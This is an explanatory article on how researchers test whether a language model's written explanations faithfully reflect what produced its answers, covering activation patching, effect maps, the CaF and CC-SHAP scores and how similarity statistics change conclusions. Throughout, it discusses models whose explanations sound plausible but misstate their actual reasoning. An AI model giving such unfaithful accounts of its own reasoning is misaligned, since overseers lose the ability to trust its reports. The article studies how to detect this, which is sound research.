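# Choosing a similarity statistic for comparing the causal effect maps of a model's answer and its explanation

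## How the effect maps of an answer and an explanation are made

A large language model can answer a question and then, if asked, explain its answer. The explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, rather than only sounding as though it does. One family of methods tests for faithfulness by comparing how the model's internal states affect the answer and the explanation. The experimenter intervenes on the states one at a time and records how much each one matters for the answer, then does the same for the explanation. Each record is a table of numbers, here called an effect map. A similarity statistic, meaning any formula that turns two tables into one number, is then used to score how alike the two maps are. Many such formulas exist, and they can rank the same pairs of maps differently.

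### Faithfulness and self-consistency

An explanation is usually called faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. This definition goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because a strict yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a human reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes the explanations that language models write about themselves as highly plausible and questionably faithful.

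Nobody has an independent transcript of the reasoning process to check an explanation against, so most tests edit some text and watch what the model does next. For example, a test might insert a word into the question and check whether the answer changes without the explanation mentioning that word. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argued in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that these tests measure self-consistency, a weaker property than faithfulness, which requires only that the model's outputs agree with one another. A model could pass even if entirely different mechanisms produced its answer and its explanation.

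In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju (2026) tested reasoning that models had written before answering, both by editing the text and by intervening on the models' internal states. The text-editing test gave a score of 88.2%, 11.4 percentage points higher than the internal test on the same items.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer each token position has a hidden state, a long list of numbers. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the state at position i and layer l is

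h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here a is the output of the layer's attention part, which brings in information from this and earlier positions, and m is the output of the MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. Each layer adds to the state instead of overwriting it, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Because the state is a sum, at layer 15 it still includes whatever layers 1 to 14 added at that position, so neighbouring layers hold much of the same information. Information flows only forwards through the text, so a change to the tenth token cannot affect the state at the ninth.

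### Patching one state

Activation patching means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another run and seeing what happens to the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with two prompts, and *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, uses the same pair. The procedure takes three runs:

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter saves all its hidden states. The model favours "Paris".
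- In the altered run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in". The probability of "Paris" collapses.
- In the patched run, the model reads the altered prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the state at one position and one layer with the saved state from the clean run. Everything downstream then runs as normal.

If "Paris" comes back, the copied state carried information that was enough to bring it back. Meng and colleagues put a number on this, the indirect effect:

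indirect effect = p(patched run) − p(altered run)

where p is the probability of the original answer. The total effect, p(clean run) − p(altered run), is how much damage there was to repair.

In an invented example, "Paris" has probability 0.90 in the clean run and 0.05 in the altered run, so the total effect is 0.85. When the experimenter restores the state at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in layer 15, the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.39, so the indirect effect of that state is 0.39 − 0.05 = 0.34.

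Real effects tend to be smaller. Meng and colleagues averaged across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and found a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The state at the subject's last token in layer 15 alone had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total.

A model may use a state even if the measured effect of that state is near zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component that fires only if two others, A and B, both carry the right signal. Restoring either one alone does nothing because the other is still wrong, so both have effects near zero even though the model needs both. Copying their states from the altered run into the clean one would reveal that they are needed. The effect maps described here show which single states are enough to restore an output,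 but they do not reliably show which states are needed.

### From one cell to two maps

Repeating the patched run at each of T token positions and L layers gives a T × L table of indirect effects, called the effect map. With 40 positions and 30 layers, this takes 1,200 patched runs. Meng and colleagues used such maps to find where a model recalls facts. Maps of this shape are still commonly used, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) computes one for each example.

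In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) made one map for the model's answer and another for the explanation it gave afterwards, and compared the two. The cells cover the positions of the original question from the first altered token onward, since restoring anything before that token changes nothing.

The answer is often a single token and the explanation never is. Yeo and colleagues handle this by computing an indirect effect for each token of the explanation and taking the mean. Suppose the model explained "Paris" with "It is a French landmark", and suppose the word "Paris" stays in the prompt while the model explains itself. For the same cell as before, with invented figures again:

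| Word of the explanation | Altered run | Patched run | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| is | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| a | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| French | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| landmark | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The effects sum to 0.40, so the cell's value in the explanation map is 0.40 / 5 = 0.08. The same cell's value in the answer map is 0.34.

Dividing by five shrinks every cell of the explanation map by the same factor, so it is harmless. The problem is that the average doesn't distinguish a state that supplies the reason from one that helps with the phrasing, and most words in most explanations are phrasing. For example, another state that has no effect on "French" but raises each of the other four words by 0.10 would also have a cell value of 0.08.

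There are other ways to score a long output. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values off bar charts, adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens in the answer and compares the total with that of a rival answer. Doing the same for explanations would require someone to write a rival explanation.

An explanation map is also specific to one text. Yeo and colleagues sample explanations at random from the model's output distribution, as chatbots normally do, so a second attempt at the same question can produce a different text and so a different map. They average their scores over three random seeds. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue more generally that a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness when the same model and input can yield different explanations.

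### Replacing tokens or adding noise

There are two common ways to change the input for the altered run. Meng and colleagues kept the words the same and added random Gaussian noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens, with a spread three times the normal variation of those numbers. Token replacement swaps the words for others of the same kind, as in the Colosseum example.

The two methods, noise and replacement, give different maps. Zhang and Nanda ran both on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, patching the MLP outputs at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while replacement produced barely any peak. The peak was two to five times higher under noise, depending on how many adjacent layers they restored at once. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper map.

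Their explanation is that noise disrupts more than the fact in question. They looked at sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small has a few attention heads (subunits of the attention part of a layer) that copy a name into the output. On clean sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacement kept this pattern but exchanged the names' roles. Noise spread the attention over both names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring a set of earlier heads that steer the copying recovered the output fully under replacement (1.04 on a scale where 1 is the clean run) but only about halfway under noise (0.49). So an effect measured under noise reflects both how much a state contributes to the answer and how much it helps a damaged model recover.

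Yeo and colleagues chose replacement over noise after testing both on ComVE, a dataset of paired statements in which one makes sense and the other does not. They asked Gemma2-2B-chat to confirm that a statement was illogical, then either replaced the statement with the sensible one or added noise to it. Replacement made the model switch to the opposite answer. Noise left the two answers about equally probable, and Yeo and colleagues took this as a sign that the model no longer understood the task.

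That reading is open to doubt. Cleanly removing the information would also produce equal probabilities, because a model that can no longer identify the statement should favor neither answer. Zhang and Nanda's evidence is stronger because they examined the mechanism and found it disturbed.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) still uses noise to trace how models weigh their sources. It applies the same three standard deviations, averages over ten random draws and sweeps across 64 layers. Noise also has a practical advantage, because replacement needs new tokens that line up one for one with the old ones. In one example from Yeo and colleagues, "action" replaces "parents" in the question "What kind of parents make the happiest child?" The edit keeps the length and is supposed to change the answer, but few people would write the resulting sentence, so replacement doesn't always produce natural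 text.

The choice of replacement also determines what the map measures, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre picks out the states that process the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian would pick out those that process the language. States that the change doesn't alter show no effect on the map, even if the model relies on them heavily.

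If the edit changes a single token, restoring that token's state at the bottom of the model undoes the edit, so the indirect effect there equals the total effect. This holds for the answer and for every word of the explanation. Two maps made with the same edit are therefore likely to both show large effects at the edited tokens in the early layers, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

### Probability or logit difference

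The experimenter must also choose which output quantity to measure. Yeo and colleagues, like Meng and colleagues, use probability. The main alternative is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Logits are the raw scores that the model assigns to all tokens before converting them into probabilities.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because the residual stream is a sum, and logits are roughly proportional to that sum while probabilities are not. A patch that adds 2 to a word's logit, with the other logits unchanged, multiplies the word's odds by about 7.4. This raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.07, and one of 0.30 to 0.76, so the same internal contribution is recorded as an effect of 0.06 in one case and 0.46 in the other. Since the words of an explanation start from different probabilities,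 the averaging step gives the most weight to words with probabilities near the middle of the range, where a change in logit changes the probability most.

The choice of measure changes how the effects in a map are distributed across tokens. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects at the last token of the subject and divided by the sum at its middle tokens. With replacement, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had a larger total effect than the middle tokens on probability but a smaller one on logit difference.

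Probability can also hide states that work against the answer. In the John and Mary sentences, one known attention head makes the correct name less likely. Altering the input had already reduced that name's probability to 0.03, so it could fall by at most another 0.03. The experimenters therefore missed the head when they measured probability but found it when they measured logit difference. An effect map made from probabilities can have negative cells, but their values can't be far below zero where the altered run has already brought the output close to zero.

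More recent papers also mostly favour logit difference, but they have not settled on one measure. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which maps how models count the letters in a word, uses logit difference for its layer-by-position patching because the normalised scores are more stable. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) computes three measures for the same patches on Qwen3-4B. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds a probability difference for tasks where raw logits can be misleading, on the grounds that it stays between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts.

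The choice of measure sometimes makes little difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) shows importance maps for Llama-3.1-8B, on a task about capital cities, that look almost identical under two measures. One tracks the shift in the whole output distribution and the other tracks a similarity inside the model, so neither is the plain probability of an answer. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tests a fast approximation to patching and reports nearly identical errors for probability and log-probability. This is expected for small changes, where the two move in proportion, but restoring a whole hidden state can be a large change, so the result may not apply there.

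None of this transfers neatly to explanations. A logit difference requires a wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted. "Rome" is an obvious alternative to "Paris", but "landmark" has no obvious alternative, and a word like "is" is even harder to match. Log-probability doesn't need an alternative and avoids some of the distortion, though Heimersheim and Nanda note that it changes little once a word is already nearly certain.

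### The premise, and the number that tests it

The argument for expecting the two maps to be similar is that if an explanation reports what drove the answer, then whatever drove the answer should also drive the explanation. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested an early version of this idea by checking whether the parts of the input that mattered for a model's label also mattered for its written rationale. They called this a necessary but not sufficient property of faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank likewise argue that similar contributions from the input tokens are a necessary condition. Yeo and colleagues extend the idea from tokens alone to tokens and layers inside the model.

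Similar effect maps are not sufficient to show that an explanation is faithful, because a map records where influence flows, not what the explanation states. The same states could drive both the answer and the explanation even if the explanation gives a false reason. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, adds that some components help produce fluent text of any kind, so they will appear important in both runs without carrying the cause of the answer.

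The "necessary" half of the claim is weaker, because the model produces its explanation in a separate computation, with the answer already in its context, and could in principle use the right cause in a different way. Parcalabescu and Frank concede that nobody knows how far the two computations may differ before an explanation stops being faithful.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices according to hidden preferences, then asked the models to report those preferences. They scored the trained add-on weights, rather than layers and positions, once for choosing and once for reporting. The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. But similarity varied widely among the accurate models (standard deviation 0.26), and some of them had low similarity.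 The researchers conclude that high similarity is good evidence of faithfulness, but low similarity is not strong evidence against it.

Part of the conflict is over what "faithful" means. Atkinson and colleagues call a report faithful if it is accurate, and they use "grounding" for the causal link between the report and the process it describes. A model with an accurate report and a low similarity might be right by accident. Its report would then be unfaithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, and the premise would still hold. Atkinson and colleagues' experiment does not show whether this happened. The premise is best read as a reasonable expectation that faithful explanations will tend to have more similar maps. There is no agreed point at which a pair becomes too dissimilar.

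Nor does the premise specify what "similar" means, and this is where the similarity statistic comes in. Yeo and colleagues use the cosine. With A for the answer map, E for the explanation map and the sums running over all cells,

cos(A, E) = Σ(A × E) / (√ΣA² × √ΣE²)

The cosine is 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other, 0 when the products cancel or the maps have no active cells in common, and −1 when one map is a negative multiple of the other. Yeo and colleagues call this score Causal Faithfulness (CaF). They chose the cosine because the two maps can have very different ranges, like the 0.34 and 0.08 in the example, and they wanted to compare the pattern of effects, not their size. Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP is a counterpart that compares only the contributions of input tokens.

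## Published scores on language models and how they shift

CaF follows the outline of the earlier CC-SHAP. The main difference is that CaF restores the model's internal states to find out what mattered, while CC-SHAP hides input tokens.

### From Shapley values to CC-SHAP

A Shapley value is a share of the credit for a joint result. In CC-SHAP the result is the probability of an output token, and the credit goes to the input tokens. The experimenter hides some of the tokens, notes how much the probability rises when one particular token comes back into view, and averages that rise over the possible sets of other tokens. For a prompt of N tokens,

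φ(j) = (1/N) × Σ [p(S and j) − p(S)] / n(S)

Here φ(j) is the Shapley value of token j, and the sum runs over every set S of other tokens. The term p(S) is the probability of the output when the model sees only the tokens in S, and n(S) is the number of sets the same size as S.

In an invented example with two tokens, the probability of "Paris" is 0.10 when both tokens are hidden, 0.50 when only "Eiffel" is revealed, 0.20 when only "Tower" is revealed and 0.90 when both are revealed. Revealing "Eiffel" adds 0.40 if "Tower" is hidden and 0.70 if it isn't, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The Shapley value of "Tower" is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.80, the total increase in probability from revealing both tokens.

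The number of sets doubles with every extra token. A 50-token prompt has about 10^15 of them, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of 101.

Shapley values for different output words are hard to compare, because they depend on how probable each word was in the first place. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore convert them into contribution ratios, dividing each value by the total size of all the values for that word:

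r(j) = φ(j) / Σ|φ(i)|

In the example, the ratios are 0.69 for "Eiffel" and 0.31 for "Tower". An explanation has many words, so each input token has one ratio per explanation word, and the experimenters take the mean. CC-SHAP is one minus the cosine distance between the answer's ratios and the explanation's mean ratios, which equals the cosine between them.

Parcalabescu and Frank explain why they normalise the values, but they give no reason for preferring the cosine to other statistics. Their definition leaves the measure of divergence open, and they use the cosine distance. Normalising can turn tiny, noisy values into large ratios when no input token contributes much to a word of the explanation. They added a check to catch such words, which they say are very rare.

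Suppose the answer in the example relies more on "Eiffel" but the explanation relies more on "Tower", with mean ratios of 0.20 for "Eiffel" and 0.60 for "Tower". CC-SHAP is still 0.68 because all the contributions are positive. The score can be near zero only if the two runs rely on different tokens, or if some tokens help in one run and hurt in the other.

### What CaF changes

CaF is also a cosine similarity, but Yeo and colleagues compute it between full maps of positions and layers. They average the raw effects of the explanation's words instead of averaging ratios. They added the layers because input-level scores show which words influence the model but not how it processes them.

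They also argue that hiding tokens is a poor way to find out which ones matter, since the resulting prompt is unlike the model's normal input. They tested this on Gemma2-2B-chat with ComVE, whose paired statements differ in only a few tokens, which they expected to matter more than the rest. Activation patching gave those tokens more importance in nearly 95% of cases, whichever statement the model was given. SHAP did so in only 12% of cases when the model was given the sensible statement.

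The 95% is less impressive than it looks. Restoring an edited token's early state undoes the edit, so patching almost guarantees large effects at that token. As for the 12%, Yeo and colleagues concede that the tokens that change a prediction need not be the ones with the highest attribution.

### The experiments

Parcalabescu and Frank scored 11 models: the base and chat versions of LLaMA 2 (7B and 13B), Mistral (7B) and Falcon (7B and 40B), plus GPT-2. A chat version is a base model trained further to follow requests, a step called instruction tuning. They used 100 questions from each of five tasks: ComVE; e-SNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another; and three reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection.

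Yeo and colleagues tested six Gemma 2 models, the base and chat versions at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used ComVE, e-SNLI and CoS-E, again with 100 questions per task. CoS-E consists of commonsense questions with five options each. They wrote the replacement words for CoS-E and e-SNLI by hand.

In the study, the base models' prompts included three worked examples before each question and the chat models' prompts included none, so any difference in score between the two could come from the prompt as well as from the training.

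The researchers also computed three variants of CaF. The position-only score combines the effects of all layers at each token before taking the cosine, and the layer-only score combines the effects of all tokens at each layer. For the windowed score, they used the full map but restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time instead of one.

The table gives their mean scores, multiplied by 100, with the base model on the left of each arrow and the chat model on the right.

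| Task | Size | CaF | Position-only | Layer-only | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 2B | 13 → 25 | 20 → 33 | 10 → 20 | 62 → 74 |
| CoS-E | 9B | 18 → 39 | 23 → 49 | 9 → 35 | 35 → 89 |
| CoS-E | 27B | 34 → 37 | 43 → 45 | 19 → 33 | 40 → 15 |
| e-SNLI | 2B | 8 → 11 | 14 → 12 | 5 → 8 | 65 → 64 |
| e-SNLI | 9B | 26 → 41 | 30 → 50 | 21 → 37 | 37 → 91 |
| e-SNLI | 27B | 34 → 39 | 42 → 40 | 16 → 27 | 62 → 54 |
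| ComVE | 2B | −6 → 44 | −6 → 54 | 5 → 43 | 82 → 98 |
| ComVE | 9B | 24 → 40 | 33 → 53 | 17 → 35 | 47 → 91 |
| ComVE | 27B | 39 → 51 | 51 → 61 | 23 → 46 | 82 → 76 |

### Collapsing the map

Yeo and colleagues conclude that chat models give more faithful explanations. The chat model scores higher in all nine pairs on CaF, but in only seven on the position-only score. One exception is the 27B model on e-SNLI, where instruction tuning raises CaF from 34 to 39 but lowers the position-only score from 42 to 40.

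That reversal is probably too small to mean much. Yeo and colleagues publish no error bars. Atkinson and colleagues, who also used a cosine, give a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference between two groups of 32 models, which implies a standard error of about 0.05. If scores for single questions vary about as much as those for single models, the difference between two means of 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points on the table's scale.

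The sign change for the 2B base model on ComVE is larger, from −6 on the full map to +5 on the layer-only version. This can happen even in a single layer with two token positions. If the answer map has effects of 0.3 and −0.1 there, and the explanation map has −0.1 and 0.3, the cell-by-cell cosine is −0.6. But both maps have the same layer total, 0.2, so they agree perfectly at the layer level.

In the table, the position-only score is higher than the full-map score for 17 of the 18 models and tasks, and equal to it for the other. The layer-only score is lower than the full-map score in 17. So the maps of answers and explanations match better on which tokens matter than on which layers matter. If a token matters at layer 5 for the answer and at layer 8 for the explanation, the mismatch lowers the full-map score but not the position-only score. There is no consensus on whether such a difference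 in layers should count against an explanation.

Restoring a block of layers at once changed the mean scores by at most 4 points, but it did change the maps. In CoS-E, Yeo and colleagues saw some of the effect move from the edited tokens to the answer-option tokens. This apparently happened in both maps, which would leave the cosine nearly unchanged.

### Changing the attribution method

Switching from patching to Shapley values makes a much bigger difference. CC-SHAP rises with instruction tuning in only five of the nine pairs, and it falls for the 27B model on all three tasks. On CoS-E, the 27B chat model has the second-highest CaF of the six models and by far the lowest CC-SHAP.

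Rank correlation is 1 when two scores put the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. In the published means, each variant of CaF has a rank correlation of at least 0.89 with the full-map score on every task. The position-only score is the variant closest in kind to CC-SHAP, but its rank correlation with CC-SHAP is only 0.14 on CoS-E, 0.14 on e-SNLI and 0.26 on ComVE. These figures are rough because there are only six models per task, but the difference is large.

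Those two scores differ in more than the attribution method. CC-SHAP also covers the tokens before the edit, and it averages ratios, whereas CaF averages raw effects. The table doesn't show how much each difference affects the scores.

Conclusions about model size also depend on the choice of statistic. On all three tasks, CaF for the base models rises with each increase in size, while CC-SHAP falls from 2B to 9B and rises again at 27B. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with size among their models. They found higher scores for chat models in the LLaMA 2 and Mistral families, but no clear trend for Falcon.

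Even the CaF trends have an explanation that doesn't involve faithfulness. In single examples, Yeo and colleagues noticed that the explanation maps of the smaller base models were noisier than those of the chat models. Noise lowers a cosine regardless of the explanation's content, so a more capable model might have a higher CaF only because its maps are cleaner. That would fit their findings that CaF rises with accuracy and correlates with how plausible an OpenAI model judged the explanations to be, though they urge caution about the plausibility correlation because the sample is small.

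Scores also vary with whether the model explains before or after it answers. Parcalabescu and Frank computed CC-SHAP both for explanations given after the answer and for chain-of-thought, where the model reasons in writing before it answers. On a task about what ambiguous pronouns refer to, Falcon-40B scored 0.20 when it explained afterwards and −0.21 when it reasoned first.

### Models that read images

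In a follow-up paper, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) applied CC-SHAP to four 7-billion-parameter models that take both images and text, treating patches of each image as tokens. The three models that share the LLaVA design had CC-SHAP scores below zero on VALSE, a benchmark in which a model has to tell a correct caption from a slightly wrong one. The fourth and newest model, mPLUG-Owl3, scored above zero.

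This study is unusual in identifying part of the cause. Text made up at least 85% of the total contribution when the models answered, but its share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when they explained their answers, and the image contributed more. The shift was smaller in mPLUG-Owl3.

But the scores were not negative on every task. Two of the three LLaVA-type models scored above zero on open questions about images, where the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing between options. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that most of these models are less self-consistent than the text-only models they had tested before. For the LLaVA-type models, that conclusion rests largely on the multiple-choice tasks.

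### Two sets of CC-SHAP scores that don't match

In Parcalabescu and Frank's original paper, CC-SHAP scores on ComVE range from −0.09 to 0.12 for explanations given after the answer, the only kind that Yeo and colleagues tested. Yeo and colleagues' scores on ComVE, divided by 100 to put them on the same scale, range from 0.47 to 0.98. The gap is nearly as wide on e-SNLI, where scores range from −0.11 to 0.18 in the original paper and from 0.37 to 0.91 in the later one.

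The two papers have no models in common, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The tasks also differ. In the original version of ComVE, the model sees two statements and picks the illogical one, whereas Yeo and colleagues show it one statement and ask it to confirm that the statement is illogical. They also left out the e-SNLI items whose correct label is "neutral". These changes could contribute to the difference in scores, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap between around zero and around 0.8 on their own.

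A difference in the code could also explain the high scores. The documentation for Yeo and colleagues' code release, SenticNet's *Causal Faithfulness*, lists CC-SHAP as an option alongside the other tests. It defines CaF as a cosine similarity and mentions no other divergence, so a different statistic does not seem to be the cause. The documentation does not explain the high scores.

Implementations of CC-SHAP vary. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) adapts the score to emails, replacing each hidden token with a padding token and rescaling both sets of values before taking the cosine. The rescaling does not affect the score, because multiplying a vector by a positive number leaves its cosine with another vector unchanged. The choice of filler could matter, since the model reads it in place of the missing words.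 The choice of tokens to compare could also matter. If they included fixed instructions that strongly affect every output, the cosine would rise on every question.

The high scores look unusual beside a third set of results. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared the input tokens behind answers and explanations on a much larger scale, with over 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations from two LLaMA 3 models. Instead of Shapley values, it used two attribution methods that need less compute. LIME hides random groups of tokens and fits a simple model to the results, and layer integrated gradients uses the model's gradients. The mean cosines ranged from about 0.02 to 0.16, close to the range in the original CC-SHAP paper.

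Yeo and colleagues' CC-SHAP scores may still be correct. Running both implementations on one model with the same questions would show whether the difference comes from the code or the models. Until then, CC-SHAP scores from different papers cannot be compared directly. The comparison of attribution methods above is also in doubt. If the code inflates CC-SHAP by different amounts for different models, it would change their order, and part of the disagreement with CaF would be an artefact.

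### Scores without a baseline

Whether a CaF of 0.34 is high depends on the scores the statistic gives when the explanation has nothing to do with the answer. Those scores form its null distribution, and neither Yeo and colleagues nor Parcalabescu and Frank report one.

In the vision study, Parcalabescu and Frank say a CC-SHAP of 0 means no self-consistency. That may be roughly right when positive and negative contributions balance out. When most contributions are positive, unrelated runs can score well above zero. The "Eiffel" and "Tower" example suggests this, because its cosine was 0.68 even though the emphasis was reversed.

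CaF should have a baseline above zero because the answer map and the explanation map come from the same edit. Yeo and colleagues found that in CoS-E, the edited tokens tended to have larger effects than the answer option the model chose. This was true in all six models, and the difference was greater while the models were explaining. In an example from the 27B models, the strongest effects were in the early layers of the edited words. Two maps that share a large block of strong effects will have a fairly high cosine whatever their other values are.

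A missing baseline affects comparisons between models as well as single scores. If the edited tokens dominate one model's maps more than another's, the first model will tend to have a higher CaF even if its explanations are no more faithful. The shared edit does not guarantee a positive score, since the 2B base model has a CaF of −6 on ComVE, but this is the only negative value among the 18.

### One statistic throughout

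Every CaF and CC-SHAP score above is a cosine. Yeo and colleagues' table therefore shows how scores change when the experimenter collapses the map and, less cleanly, when the attribution method changes, but not how they would change if a different similarity statistic were used on the same maps. More recent work has mostly kept the cosine. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), for example, uses CC-SHAP to study models with weights compressed to lower precision.

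Admoni and colleagues are an exception, at least for input tokens, because they scored each pair of answer and explanation with both cosine similarity and Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the tokens' contributions. With gradient-based attributions on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the larger model had a mean cosine of 0.02 and a mean Spearman correlation of 0.42.

The choice of statistic also changed which model scored higher. With LIME, the 8-billion-parameter model had a higher mean cosine than the 3-billion-parameter model on all four datasets, but a lower Spearman correlation on three of them. For example, on the easier of two sets of science questions, the cosines were 0.14 for the larger model and 0.06 for the smaller one, while the Spearman correlations were 0.12 and 0.20.

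Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman correlation because it spreads explanations' scores further apart. They sampled five explanations for each question and recorded the best and worst scores. For the larger model on ECQA with LIME, the average worst and best cosines were 0.077 and 0.087, while the Spearman correlations were 0.05 and 0.32. Parcalabescu and Frank reported that CC-SHAP varied very little over three runs, even though the models wrote different explanations each time, and concluded that the input contributions were almost equal. Given Admoni and colleagues' results, the cosine may also have been too insensitive to show the differences.

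A wide spread does not prove that a statistic is better. Picking the best and worst of five explanations by a score produces a gap even if the score is pure noise, and more noise widens the gap. To show that Spearman correlation separates good explanations from bad ones, Admoni and colleagues would have needed explanations whose faithfulness they knew by some other means.

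## What cosine, correlation, rank and distance statistics ignore

A cosine of 0.02 and a Spearman correlation of 0.42 can describe the same data because each formula uses only part of the information in the maps. A small invented example shows which part. These two effect maps have three token positions (rows) and three layers (columns), with effects in percentage points:

```
A =  8  4  0        G =  8  0  4
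     0  2  2             2  0  0
     0  0  4             2  4  0
```

G has the same nine values as A, but only the largest is in the same cell, and no other cell has an effect in both maps. If A is the answer's map and G is the explanation's, the answer and explanation share one important state and otherwise depend on different states.

Four more explanation maps are altered copies of A: 0.1A, which is ten times weaker; −A, with every sign reversed; A + 5, with 5 added to every cell; and the layer-reversed A, with its columns in the opposite order.

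Before comparing two maps, the experimenter usually flattens each one by writing its rows one after another in a single list. Map A becomes 8, 4, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, 4.

### Cosine and Pearson correlation

The cosine divides by each map's length (the square root of its sum of squares), so overall scale cancels out, and A and 0.1A have a cosine of 1. Reversing the signs of one map changes only the cosine's sign. For A and G, the only non-zero product is 8 × 8 = 64, and each map has a sum of squares of 104, so the cosine is 64 / 104 = 0.62.

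Adding a constant changes the cosine, even though it leaves the pattern the same. The cosine between A and A + 5 is only 0.87, and adding 5 to both A and G raises their cosine from 0.62 to 0.92.

Pearson correlation removes the constant by subtracting each map's mean before taking the cosine:

r(A, E) = Σ(A − mean A)(E − mean E) / (√Σ(A − mean A)² × √Σ(E − mean E)²)

Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each map's mean, so A and A + 5 have a correlation of 1. A and G both have a mean of 2.22. Subtracting it reduces the numerator of their cosine from 64 to 19.6 and the denominator from 104 to 59.6, which gives a correlation of 0.33.

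Cosine and Pearson correlation are equal when both means are zero. *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues, 2019) showed that common word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, nearly meet this condition. Only 0.03% of the vectors had a mean above 0.05 in absolute value, so the choice between cosine and Pearson made no significant difference. Effect maps are different because restoring a clean state usually helps, which makes most of the sizeable effects positive.

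Cosine and Pearson correlation can differ greatly when every value is positive. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) compares the importance scores (0.32, 0.20, 0.42) with (0.21, 0.30, 0.12). Their cosine is about 0.8, which looks like good agreement. But the most important feature in each list is the least important in the other, and the Pearson correlation is −1.00 to two decimals.

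It isn't obvious that the mean should be subtracted, though. An indirect effect of zero means that restoring the state did nothing. Pearson correlation replaces that meaningful zero point with the average cell, so the score depends on how many empty cells the experimenter includes. Adding 81 cells that are zero in both A and G leaves the cosine at 0.62 but raises the Pearson correlation from 0.33 to 0.60.

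Removing a constant is easier to justify if the constant comes from the measurement. If an experimenter recorded the probability in each patched run and forgot to subtract the probability in the altered run, every cell would be too high by the same amount. That mistake would change the cosine but not the Pearson correlation.

### Spearman and Kendall correlation

Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and then takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Tied cells share the average of the ranks they occupy. The four zeros in A occupy ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5. The Spearman correlation between A and G is −0.26. The shared value of 8 has the top rank in both maps, but the other eight cells outweigh it.

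Changes that keep a map's cells in the same order, such as squaring every value in A, don't affect its Spearman correlation with another map. For a one-token answer, the probability and log-probability maps have identical ranks, because every cell's effect is measured from the same altered run, so a cell with a larger effect on probability also has a larger effect on log-probability. This isn't guaranteed for the explanation map, where averaging over words can change the order, or for the logit difference, which also depends on a rival answer.

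Admoni and colleagues give a common shortcut for Spearman correlation, where d is the difference between a cell's two ranks and n is the number of cells:

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

They average tied ranks, but the shortcut formula is exact only when there are no ties. For A and G it gives −0.13 instead of −0.26. Exact ties are probably rare in their attributions, so the error should be small. The error would be larger for an effect map with many cells at exactly zero.

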